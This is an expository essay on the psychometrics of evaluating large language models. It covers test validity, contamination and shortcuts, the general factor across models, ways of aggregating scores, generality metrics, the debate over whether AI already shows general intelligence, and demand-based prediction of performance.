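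The paper's worked example comes from a personality questionnaire. One item asks how far the subject agrees with the description "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which is meant to indicate open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, the item had a loading of 0.60 on that trait. On a standardised scale, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait accounts for, which here is 36%. When Sühr, Dorner and colleagues gave the questionnaire 100 times to a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so open-mindedness accounted for only about 6% of the variation.

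This is a small demonstration. It treats 100 runs of one model as a population, which the paper concedes is disputable, and the model gave the same answer every time to 18 of the 60 items. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) provides earlier evidence by comparing three models with about a million people who had taken a questionnaire online. People who agree that they are extraverted usually disagree that they are introverted, but the models tended to agree with both. When the models answered a second questionnaire while playing various characters, their answers didn't group into the five traits that psychologists find in people. All three models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

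For intelligence, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues offer arguments rather than a comparable experiment. They imagine a new benchmark whose creators cite its correlation with other benchmarks as evidence that it measures general intelligence. The correlation might exist only because larger models with more training data score higher on all the benchmarks. They also point out that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer could raise a model's average by training it on legal questions, and it would be absurd to say this made the model more generally intelligent.

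The personality results can't simply be extended to intelligence. A personality item has no correct answer, so a system can produce a profile just by tending to agree, but that tendency won't solve a hard logic problem. If a system solves a problem it has never seen, it can solve that problem, whatever the loadings are. To infer what else it can do, the tester needs to know whether success on the item goes with the same other abilities as it does in people. For the 2003 program, it plainly didn't. For current language models, the answer may vary from test to test, and researchers can find out only by giving them the tests. The paper therefore makes a stronger case against interpreting the scores as human traits than against using human tests at all, and it allows that comparisons with people can offer valuable insights.

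### Whether a score needs only to predict

One reply is that it doesn't matter what a test measures if its scores are useful. An employer who hires with a puzzle test may not care whether it measures "reasoning", as long as people with high scores do better at the job. Someone choosing between AI systems could take the same attitude.

Some evidence supports this reply. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of well-known image-recognition benchmarks with new pictures, the models ranked in roughly the same order. But their percentage scores changed considerably, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues cite later work in which the order was stable only among models trained on the same data. A person and a language model have had very different training. A benchmark might therefore be a good guide to which of two similar models will do better on a similar task, but a poor guide to whether either will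 do better than a person.

A test that predicts behaviour in people may also fail to do so in machines. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They then had the models write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to black and white house-hunters, and advise on moral dilemmas. The questionnaire scores were related to one another much as they are in people. For example, models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). But the scores were only weakly related to behaviour, and for sexism and racism the relation was negative, so models that appeared less prejudiced on the questionnaire tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. The researchers suggest that a blunt statement about women triggers a model's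 safety training, whereas a request for a reference letter doesn't.

These questionnaires test attitudes, and a model can't do well on a test of ability just by giving the socially acceptable answer. Still, a researcher who had looked only at the correlations between the questionnaires would have thought they worked. To know that a test predicts performance, someone has to compare its scores with later performance in the kind of system being tested. Even then, the test might not predict the performance of a new system, for instance if its developer had trained it on that style of question. It helps to know why a score predicts performance, and one approach is to estimate what each task demands of the subject. But successful prediction wouldn't show that a model and a person with equal scores have equal ability.

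### Memorised answers, shortcuts and wording

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can happen unintentionally, because developers train models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where people post test questions and discuss the answers.

The standard check for contamination is to write new questions of the same kind. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) commissioned new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems. Some models' accuracy fell by as much as 8 percentage points on the new problems, though the leading models of the time lost very little. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) think contamination has probably contributed to the rise in GSM8K scores. They advise test designers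 to keep some items private and to include a "canary string", a unique piece of text that makes it easier to detect the test in training data.

A shortcut is a way of getting the right answer without the ability that the item was meant to test. Shortcuts can survive even when every question is new. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?*, gave models puzzles about coloured grids and asked them to state the rule they had used as well as produce the answer. When the grids were in text form, some models matched people's accuracy, but their rules more often relied on superficial features of the grids. When the grids were images, the models' accuracy dropped sharply, although they sometimes stated the right rule and then drew the wrong grid. Accuracy alone made the models look too good at abstract reasoning in one format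 and too bad in the other. (A stated rule isn't conclusive either, since a model may describe its method incorrectly.)

A test can also measure a different ability from the one it is named for. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to say who is strong. The correct answer is that there's no way to tell. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it is bad at reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the models' accuracy ranking on BBQ was closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests.

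Models' answers can also depend on how a question is worded and formatted. When Jung and colleagues reversed the answer options on their questionnaires, which has little effect on people, many models changed their answers. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, gave the same answer to only 19% of the items on the sexism test. Replacing the colon after "Your answer" with a question mark had less effect, and most models kept at least three quarters of their answers. Rephrasing the items made most models about as inconsistent as it made a sample of 150 Americans, so some inconsistency is normal in people too.

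The format of a test can affect the results more than its subject does. Desai and colleagues examined tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests) and tried to predict how closely the rankings from any two tests would agree. A shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted agreement about twice as strongly as a shared subject (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). If all the reasoning tests in a battery are multiple choice and another model grades all the social tests, a difference between the two scores may come from the formats.

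Desai and colleagues also asked whether tests of reasoning and tests of knowledge measure separate things. They fitted one statistical model that gave each AI system a single ability across a pair of tests, and another that gave it a separate ability for each test. They compared how well the two models predicted answers they had held back. Their measure was AUC, the probability that a statistical model gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Using separate abilities raised AUC by 0.011 for a reasoning test paired with a knowledge test, and by 0.016 for two reasoning tests. So a reasoning test was no easier to tell apart from a knowledge test than from another reasoning test. This doesn't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same capacity in machines, because larger and better-trained AI systems may be better at both.

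Benchmark designers seldom rule out such problems. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks that define what they measure | 78.2% |
| Definitions that are contested (among benchmarks with a definition) | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks with some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Benchmarks with a human baseline | 32.4% |
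| Benchmarks with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. About a fifth required answers in a special format, which could itself cause a model to fail, so they recommend testing the ability to follow a format and other incidental skills separately. Their review leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, and the reviewers agreed with one another only moderately.

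### Controls from research on animals and infants

Psychologists who study animals and infants have long worked with subjects who can't explain their answers and may not understand the task. They have learned to ask whether something other than the ability being tested could explain a success or a failure.

The classic example of a false success is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, Hans began to fail. He had been responding to tiny movements that questioners unintentionally made when he reached the right number.

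Gibbons are an example of false failure. They seemed less intelligent than other apes because they did badly on tasks in which they had to pull in food with a string lying on a flat surface. Their long, hook-like hands are good for swinging through trees but bad for picking up something flat, so the tasks measured their hands rather than their intelligence. When Benjamin Beck raised the strings off the surface in the 1960s, the gibbons solved the problem.

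Infants can also pass a test without using the ability it is meant to measure. In a 2007 study by Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, babies watched one puppet help a climber up a hill and another push it down, and then mostly reached for the helper. The researchers took this as evidence that babies judge others by their social behaviour. Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies preferred the pusher. A later replication in dozens of laboratories found no preference for the helper.

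The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued in a lecture at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2025 that AI researchers should adopt these methods. She recommends that they look for and control for other explanations of a result, try many variations of each task, study a system's errors as closely as its successes, and replicate one another's work. She also stresses the difference between performance and ability, which she calls competence.

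Earlier researchers had found that GPT-3 could solve puzzles such as "if a b c d changes to a b c e, what does i j k l change to?" about as well as people. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) tested people and language models on the same kind of puzzle, but with a shuffled alphabet that was shown to them. People still did well, but the models' accuracy fell. As a check that the models understood the new alphabet, Lewis and Mitchell asked them separately which letter came next in it, and they could usually answer. This suggested that the models' skill at the puzzles depended on the familiar alphabet, though a control like this can be hard to interpret.

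Webb, Holyoak and Lu, who had done the earlier work, replied that the new puzzles also require the subject to count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models were bad at. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to do the counting, it performed about as well as people. They saw the shuffled alphabet as being like the string on the flat surface. One can object that GPT-4 with code is a different subject from GPT-4 without it, but the disagreement is now about a specific skill that researchers can test on its own.

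Machines have some advantages as test subjects. Babies get tired and remember earlier trials, but a tester can restart a model for every question and repeat the experiment thousands of times with one word changed. Researchers can also give every model the same extra training on a type of test before comparing them, so that none benefits from having seen more of it. If a model improves greatly after a little practice with the format, its earlier failure was weak evidence that it lacked the ability.

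## Whether scores on separate tests add up to general ability

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Psychologists use the term "positive manifold" for this pattern, in which all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another across the people who take them. The average correlation between two tests of ability is about 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and researchers have found similar patterns in dogs, mice and orangutans. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single general ability, which he called g.

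People who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. This pattern, called the positive manifold, lets a psychologist learn a lot about a person from a short test. Language models show it even more strongly than people do. Whether a tester can likewise measure a few of a model's capacities and infer the rest depends on why the scores correlate, and a general ability is only one possible reason.

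### Finding the first principal component

Principal component analysis is a common way to summarise many correlated scores with one number. The tester first rescales the scores on each test to have an average of zero and a variance of one. The tester then finds the weights, one for each test, that make the weighted total vary as much as possible between subjects. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise the tester could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights. This weighted total is the first principal component, and its variance is the first eigenvalue of the table of correlations.

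Suppose three tests all correlate with one another at 0.8. Nothing distinguishes one test from another here, so each gets the same weight, 1/√3. The variance of the weighted total is

(1/3) × (1 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.8) = 2.6.

The three 1s are the variances of the tests, and the 0.8 appears six times because each of the three pairs counts twice. The total variance of three rescaled tests is 3, so the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of it. The other two components each have a variance of 0.2.

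These percentages are easy to misread. If the three tests were unrelated, the first component would still account for a third of the variance, and for more with few subjects, because some correlations arise by chance. Factor analysis also gives a slightly different figure from principal component analysis (80% rather than 87% in the example), because a general factor includes only the variation that the tests share.

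### The general factor among language models

Ilić and Gignac (2023, revised 2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used scores from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates from the 3,862 models listed there, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge, nine of them assembled from parts of MMLU. Every test correlated positively with every other, at 0.73 on average. A general factor accounted for 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in people. The test most closely correlated with the general factor was a mixture of algebra, statistics and econometrics.

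One reason for the stronger factor may be that models' scores are more reliable. Models can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired or distracted as people do, and half of the 12 tests had about 300 questions or more. On the six shortest tests the average correlation was 0.63, lower than 0.73 but still higher than in people. Another reason may be that the battery was narrow. It had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and its three knowledge tests correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. Narrowness probably isn't the whole explanation either, because the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60.

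Ilić and Gignac call the factor "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or achievement. Achievement means what a system has learned to do, while intelligence requires solving problems that are new to it. In an earlier paper, Gignac and Eva Szodorai argued that the evidence on language models may fit achievement better because of how developers train them. Factor analysis can't distinguish between the two, because differences in training could make the scores correlate even if the models couldn't solve new problems.

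In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) followed the factor over time, using 14 benchmarks and 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Because 58% of the scores were missing, the main analysis covers only the 19 models with scores on all of five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and GPQA Diamond (postgraduate science). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance. Krakauer then dropped GPQA Diamond and analysed the models from each period separately.

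| Period | Number of models | First component's share of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in 2023 all the leading companies were training bigger models on more data, so their models differed mainly in size and amount of training data. The companies' approaches then diverged, as some trained models specially for coding and, from September 2024, some released reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering.

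The figure of 64% is very weak evidence for this, because it comes from four models. If four models took four completely unrelated benchmarks, chance correlations alone would give a first component of about 60% on average. The earlier fall, from 92% to 80%, has a little more behind it, and on five benchmarks the same two periods give 92% and 77%, with seven models each. Krakauer checked the results against chance by repeatedly shuffling each benchmark's scores among the models. The first component was always stronger than chance would explain, but in no analysis did the check confirm a second one. (It couldn't be applied to the last period at all, for lack of models.)

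The correlations may also have fallen because, by 2024, the leading models were close to full marks on some of these benchmarks. When scores bunch near the ceiling, the remaining differences come mostly from luck and flawed questions, so correlations drop even if the models are no more specialised than before.

### What a factor can't reveal about one system

Spearman's g, the general factor in test scores, captures how a group of subjects varies. It doesn't measure how general any one of them is, as Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) stress in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*. Calculating g requires correlations between tests across subjects, so it can't be calculated from a single model's scores.

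Correlations also don't depend on averages. If a strong general factor runs through a set of tests that includes one of memory, lowering every model's memory score by 40 points would leave the factor unchanged, even though all the models would now be very poor at remembering things. Conversely, a hundred equally capable generalists whose scores differed only by luck would show no general factor.

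Gignac and Szodorai accept this consequence. They propose that "artificial general intelligence" should refer to the positive manifold itself and not to a level of ability, since psychologists find general intelligence among people at every level. On that definition, a group of weak models could have AGI. The definition is coherent, but it means that finding a general factor among 591 models is no evidence that any of them can do most of what people can do.

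### Other reasons for scores to correlate

Scores can correlate because all the models are improving over time. Let each model's score on a test be the sum of two parts, T + E. T depends only on when the model came out and has a variance of 4 across the models. E is independent noise, different for each test, with a variance of 1. Each test then has a variance of 5, and any two tests share only T, so their correlation is

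4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8.

With three such tests, the first component again accounts for 87% of the variance. But the trend could come from one team improving coding, another mathematics and a third reading, with no ability common to all three skills.

Krakauer tested this possibility by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing only the differences from the line. Models that were unusually good at mathematics for their release date also tended to be unusually good on the other benchmarks. Removing the trend lowered the first component's share of the variance from 90% to 77% on the five benchmarks, and from 93% to 81% on four benchmarks with 22 models. If the trend had been the only cause of the correlations, removing it would have left them at about zero, as in the invented example.

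Release date is therefore only part of the explanation. But two models released in the same month can differ enormously in size and training budget, and adjusting for release date doesn't remove these differences. Ilić and Gignac found that a model's number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. Greater size may give a model more of some general ability, or it could equally help the model learn many separate things.

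That second possibility resembles the sampling theory that the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 as an alternative to Spearman's. Thomson suggested that each test draws on many small, independent elements of the mind, and that tests correlate because they share some of these elements. Suppose there are 1,000 elements, and each test uses a random 800 of them. Any two tests then share about 640. If a subject's score is the sum of the elements used, and all the elements vary equally, the correlation is about 640/800 = 0.8. With three tests, the first component again accounts for 87% of the variance, even though no single general ability produced the scores.

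In mutualism, a theory of development that Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, abilities start out independent, but each helps the others grow. A child with a large vocabulary gets more out of mathematics lessons, and what she learns there may help her reason about other things. After some years the abilities correlate, though no single ability caused the others. On both theories the general factor summarises abilities without causing them, as a share index summarises share prices.

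Which explanation is right matters most when a new test is unlike the previous ones. If one capacity drives every score, a high general score is good evidence about performance on any test that relies on that capacity. If overlap between tests explains the scores, the general score predicts a new result only to the extent that the new test overlaps with the earlier ones. Researchers could compare the explanations more directly in machines than in people, for example by training copies of a model on one narrow skill and checking which other scores rise. If the size of each rise closely matched how much content the test shared with that skill, the result would favour Thomson's account, though it wouldn't rule out a general capacity as well.

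Krakauer also looks for specialisation by removing the general factor, the first component, from the five-benchmark scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and Krakauer concludes that models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But these negative correlations come largely from the method. When the tests all correlate about equally, removing the first component leaves each score's difference from the model's own average. Those differences must sum to zero, so if some are positive, others must be negative. With five equally correlated tests, the remaining correlations would all be −0.25 even if there were no trade-offs.

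The individual pairs are more informative than the average. MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at +0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at +0.53, while GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. This pattern suggests a difference between solving very hard problems and carrying out routine steps correctly. But the evidence comes from 19 models and a tenth of the variance, and the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond nearly disappeared from one period to the next.

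### Combining the scores of one system

If a factor can't show how general a single system is, the tester has to look at that system's own profile of scores. The most familiar summary is the arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues used for their ten domains. It lets a strength in one domain make up for a weakness in another. The geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of the ten scores) and the harmonic mean (10 divided by the sum of their reciprocals) allow less of this. The strictest summary is the lowest score.

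| Scores in ten domains | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Nine at 100, one at 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| Nine at 100, one at 1 | 90 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| Nine at 100, one at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The arithmetic mean is about 90 in every row, so it doesn't distinguish a balanced system from one with a complete gap. The geometric mean is too sensitive to the lowest score. It falls from 63 to 0 when the weakest domain drops by a single point, which is well within the error of most tests.

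Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. All four summaries belong to one family,

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p),

where s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p becomes more and more negative. Fourati calculates Mₚ for values of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results. A system with equal scores in all domains keeps the same total, while an uneven one loses marks.

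On this measure GPT-5 falls from 58% to 24%, and GPT-4 from 27% to 7%. (Fourati's starting figure for GPT-5 is a point higher than the one on Hendrycks and colleagues' website.) GPT-5 falls mainly because it scores zero on long-term memory storage. In one simulation, Fourati raises that zero to 30 and keeps the other nine scores the same. The arithmetic mean rises by three points, but the geometric mean rises from 16 to 55.

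The geometric mean of a profile with a zero in it should be 0, but Fourati gets 16 by replacing any zero with a millionth of full marks, partly to stop the calculation from collapsing. Replacing it with a hundredth of full marks would give 39. No test of memory is precise enough to tell a millionth from a hundredth, so the result depends in large part on an arbitrary choice.

The result also depends on how the designers divided cognition into domains. Hendrycks and colleagues treat storing memories and retrieving them as separate domains, and GPT-5 scored 0 on storage and 40 on retrieval. Burnell and colleagues treat memory as one faculty. If Fourati had merged the two domains into one with a score of 20, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been 55 instead of 16, with no change in what the model can do. The arithmetic mean would have risen only from 58 to 62.

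Fourati argues that the stricter figures are more realistic because they agree with results on hard reasoning benchmarks. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on a collection of difficult language tasks. But a benchmark's percentages depend on how hard its designers made the questions, so 18% on one scale doesn't corroborate 24% on another. The better argument is that a severe weakness in one domain can spoil performance in others, because reasoning depends on working memory and learning depends on lasting memory.

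That argument works only for domains on which other abilities depend. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, so using the lowest score as the overall score would give her zero, which is an absurd measure of her general intelligence. A tester therefore has to decide which capacities are indispensable before choosing an average. For many purposes, it would be simpler to publish the separate scores and state a minimum for each capacity the work requires.

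### Measuring generality by difficulty

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues offer a measure of one system's generality that doesn't require dividing the items into domains. They consider a system general if it solves all the problems up to some level of difficulty, whatever the subject. A specialist solves some very hard problems but fails easy ones outside its speciality.

The tester gives each item a difficulty, h, and plots the share of items that the system solves at each difficulty, ψ(h). The system's capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve. To see how the successes are distributed, the tester also calculates M, the area under the curve h × ψ(h), which is larger when more of the successes are on hard items. The spread is then

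S = √(2M − Ψ²),

and generality is 1/S. Take four invented systems and items whose difficulty runs evenly from 0 to 10.

| What the system solves | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 5, nothing above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | Infinite |
| 80% of items up to 5, 20% above | 5 | 17.5 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| Half the items at every difficulty | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.20 |
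| Nothing up to 5, everything above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

All four systems solve half the items, so an ordinary average would give them the same score. The system in the third row might be very good at algebra and geometry but very bad at the other two subjects. The measure detects this imbalance even if the tester hasn't sorted the items by subject, because failing easy questions in the weak subjects counts against the system.

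Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to a test in which 48 people and 12 computer programs had to complete series of letters. They estimated each item's difficulty from the length and running time of a program that could generate the series. Two of the programs tested looked for regular steps through the alphabet. These two did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they could solve some hard series with regular steps but failed simple ones that followed another pattern.

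In another test, 496 people tried to collect as many dots as possible on their way through a maze. No factor accounted for more than about 12% of the variance in the scores, so there was no strong general factor. Some people were still very general, in that they consistently solved mazes up to a certain difficulty. An individual can therefore be general even when there is no strong general factor across the group, at least within one kind of task.

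The measure's main weakness is that its results depend on how difficulty is defined. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 computer programs that sort iris flowers into three species. On one scale, a flower was difficult if its closest matches belonged to other species, and the most general program was a type of decision tree. On another, difficulty depended on how many yes-or-no questions it took to classify the flower, and a completely different method ranked as the most general. The choice of scale would matter even more for comparisons between people and machines. If items are ranked by how hard they are for people, a machine that gets some hard items right and some easy ones wrong will look like a specialist. The measure also can't detect a gap in a subject that none of the items covers.

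Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would drop the concept of intelligence and evaluate only generality. They define generality as expected performance across an environment of tasks, which doesn't require a hidden trait behind the scores. This avoids the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, but someone still has to choose and weight the tasks. They also recommend the measure based on spread, but write the formula differently. Under their version, a system that solves everything up to difficulty 10 counts as less general than one that solves everything up to 5, so the 2021 formula is better.

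### The argument that AI is already generally intelligent

Some researchers think existing test scores are enough to show general ability. In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that current language models have general intelligence by any reasonable standard.

The commentary summarized in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, starts from how people judge one another. We consider other people generally intelligent because they show breadth, meaning abilities in several areas such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those areas. According to the commentary, no single test is decisive but evidence accumulates, and the same should apply to machines. It would be unfair to demand perfection or mastery of every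 subject from them, because no person has either.

Johnson's account for the University of California describes three levels of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation and basic literacy. The middle is expert performance, such as a gold medal in a mathematics olympiad and postgraduate problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. Chen and colleagues think that leading models meet the lower two and that the third is a standard for superintelligence. They liken models' false statements to people's false memories and biases, which don't stop us from considering people intelligent.

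Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus replied in *Nature*. In a longer version on Marcus's blog (Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*), they argue that success on benchmarks, even across many tasks, isn't sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because the term originally implied flexibility and reliability in unfamiliar situations, and because developers can train models for the tests. They also object that similar answers can come from different processes. In one comparison, models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable. When the evidence was thin, however, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident verdicts, a difference that a battery marking only the verdicts would have missed.

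The news example is good evidence because it concerns a specific difference that testers can look for. Their economic evidence, a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, is less convincing because productivity also depends on prices, laws and how quickly firms reorganise. Their point that AI had solved only isolated and perhaps obscure mathematical problems became much less convincing after the proof about the Navier–Stokes equations later in 2026.

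Other critics question the step from behaviour to intelligence. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces this inference to functionalism, a theory of mind that has influenced thinking about AI since Alan Turing. In the comments on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin points out that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from a person's behaviour, we also know that a human brain produced the behaviour. Maudlin compares this to shopping for fruit, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not if you know that somebody has been stocking the shops with convincing fakes.

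A look-up table that covered every possible question would be extremely useful, so a tester who cares only about what a system can do might not object to it. But no real battery asks every possible question. The positive manifold gives us some reason to expect that people who answer well on the test will also answer well elsewhere, but we need separate evidence to expect the same of a machine.

Another commenter, Daniel Story, argues that Chen and colleagues shift their definition of general intelligence. They first describe it as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. When critics object that language models have no bodies, Chen and colleagues reply that requiring one would be a bias in favour of humans, citing the physicist Stephen Hawking, who communicated through synthesised speech. Story objects that their own definition is based on humans, and that people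 use cognitive abilities to control their movements.

Much of the disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues comes from different standards. Hendrycks and colleagues require competence in all ten of their domains, so a model that can't store new memories falls short however well it does in mathematics. Chen and colleagues ask whether a model shows as much breadth and depth as we would accept from an individual person. People with severe amnesia can still reason and hold a conversation, and few of us would say they lack general intelligence. But we wouldn't expect them to manage a long project without help.

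## Predicting and testing performance on unfamiliar tasks

Calling a system general implies that it would do well on tasks it has not yet been given. A good score on a fixed battery is only indirect evidence of this, because the score could come from training on material similar to the test rather than from broad ability. Results on new tasks can help distinguish these explanations.

In a hypothetical example, two systems each pass 18 of the 20 tests in a battery. A tester then writes 20 more tests, of kinds that neither developer could have prepared for. One system passes 17 of the new tests and the other passes 6.

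The evidence is stronger if the tester predicts which of the new tests a system will fail. Someone who picked three of the 20 at random would have one chance in 1,140 of naming the three that the first system failed. A tester who can do this repeatedly probably knows something about what the system can and can't do. Testers can also put the system in a situation it hasn't practised and measure how quickly it learns.

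### Rating what each question demands

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, try to predict whether a language model will answer a particular question correctly before testing the model on it. Their battery is called ADeLe, short for "annotated demand levels". A demand level rates how much of a given capacity an item requires.

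ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven are for general capacities, such as logical reasoning, attention, and understanding other minds. Five are for areas of knowledge, such as the natural sciences. The other two are for features that can make an item harder without requiring more of any capacity. Atypicality is how unusual the item is, which matters because a model may have memorized a common one. Volume is how much work the item contains. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, but they require no more mathematical ability. Zhou and colleagues also record how hard each answer is to guess, on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

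Each of the 18 scales runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", for a very high one. The levels reflect how few people would answer correctly, which matters for claims about superhuman ability. In one possible item, Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the test-taker must say where Sally will look for it. This item could be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

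Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three sample items per level. Zhou and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply the 18 rubrics to 16,108 items, which produced 289,944 ratings. The items belong to 63 tasks from 20 benchmarks, most of them presented at AI conferences in 2024.

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five of the researchers rated 50 items on each scale, with three people rating each item, and then met to settle their larger disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where 1 means perfect agreement and 0.7 is usually considered good. This supports GPT-4o's ratings, but it is weaker evidence that an outsider would understand the rubrics the same way, because the human raters helped write the paper.

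### Comparing abilities with demands

The next step is to run an AI model on the whole battery and estimate its ability on each scale. For a given scale and level, Zhou and colleagues use only the items that have no higher demand on any other scale. Otherwise a model might fail a "level 2 reasoning" item because it also required level 5 chemistry. They then fit a curve to the share of items that the model answers correctly at each level. In its simplest form, the curve is

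P = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a))),

where P is the chance of success, d is the demand level, a is the model's ability, and k determines how steeply the curve falls. When the demand equals the ability, the chance is one half. An ability of 4 therefore means that the model should solve about half of the level 4 items, not nearly all of them.

An ability estimate therefore depends less on the choice of items than an average score does. Meta's largest Llama model correctly answered 62% of the items used for the natural science curve, and its estimated ability was 4.3. Zhou and colleagues point out that putting 500 copies of every level 5 item in the battery would lower the model's average to below 40%, but would not change its success rate at each level or its estimated ability. Unlike a general factor, the estimate also uses only that model's answers.

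A model's ability profile is the list of its abilities, which can be compared with the demands of an item. In the preprint of their paper, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) give an example with four scales, in which the system's abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and the item's demands are (0, 4, 1, 0).

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Ability minus demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 |
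| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The profile predicts failure because the second ability is two levels too low, although the averages alone (2.25 for ability and 1.25 for demand) would suggest success. If k is 1.5 (an invented figure), the chance of success at that demand is 1 / (1 + e³), or about 5%. Improving the system further on the third scale wouldn't help. Raising its second ability from 2 to 4, or using a version of the item that demanded only level 2 of that ability, would give it about an even chance.

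The example assumes that a strength on one scale can't make up for a weakness on another. That seems right for a chemistry problem that requires both knowledge and arithmetic, but it isn't always true, since you can recognise a friend by her voice when it's too dark to see her face.

Profiles can also explain why a model's scores differ so much between tests that are all described as tests of mathematical reasoning. A small DeepSeek reasoning model, with 14 billion parameters, scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH, and 13.3% on the hard version. Its quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning abilities were between 4.2 and 4.5. A typical GSM8K item requires levels 2, 1 and 0 of these abilities, respectively, while the hard OlymMATH items require about level 4 and sometimes level 5.

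### How accurate the predictions were

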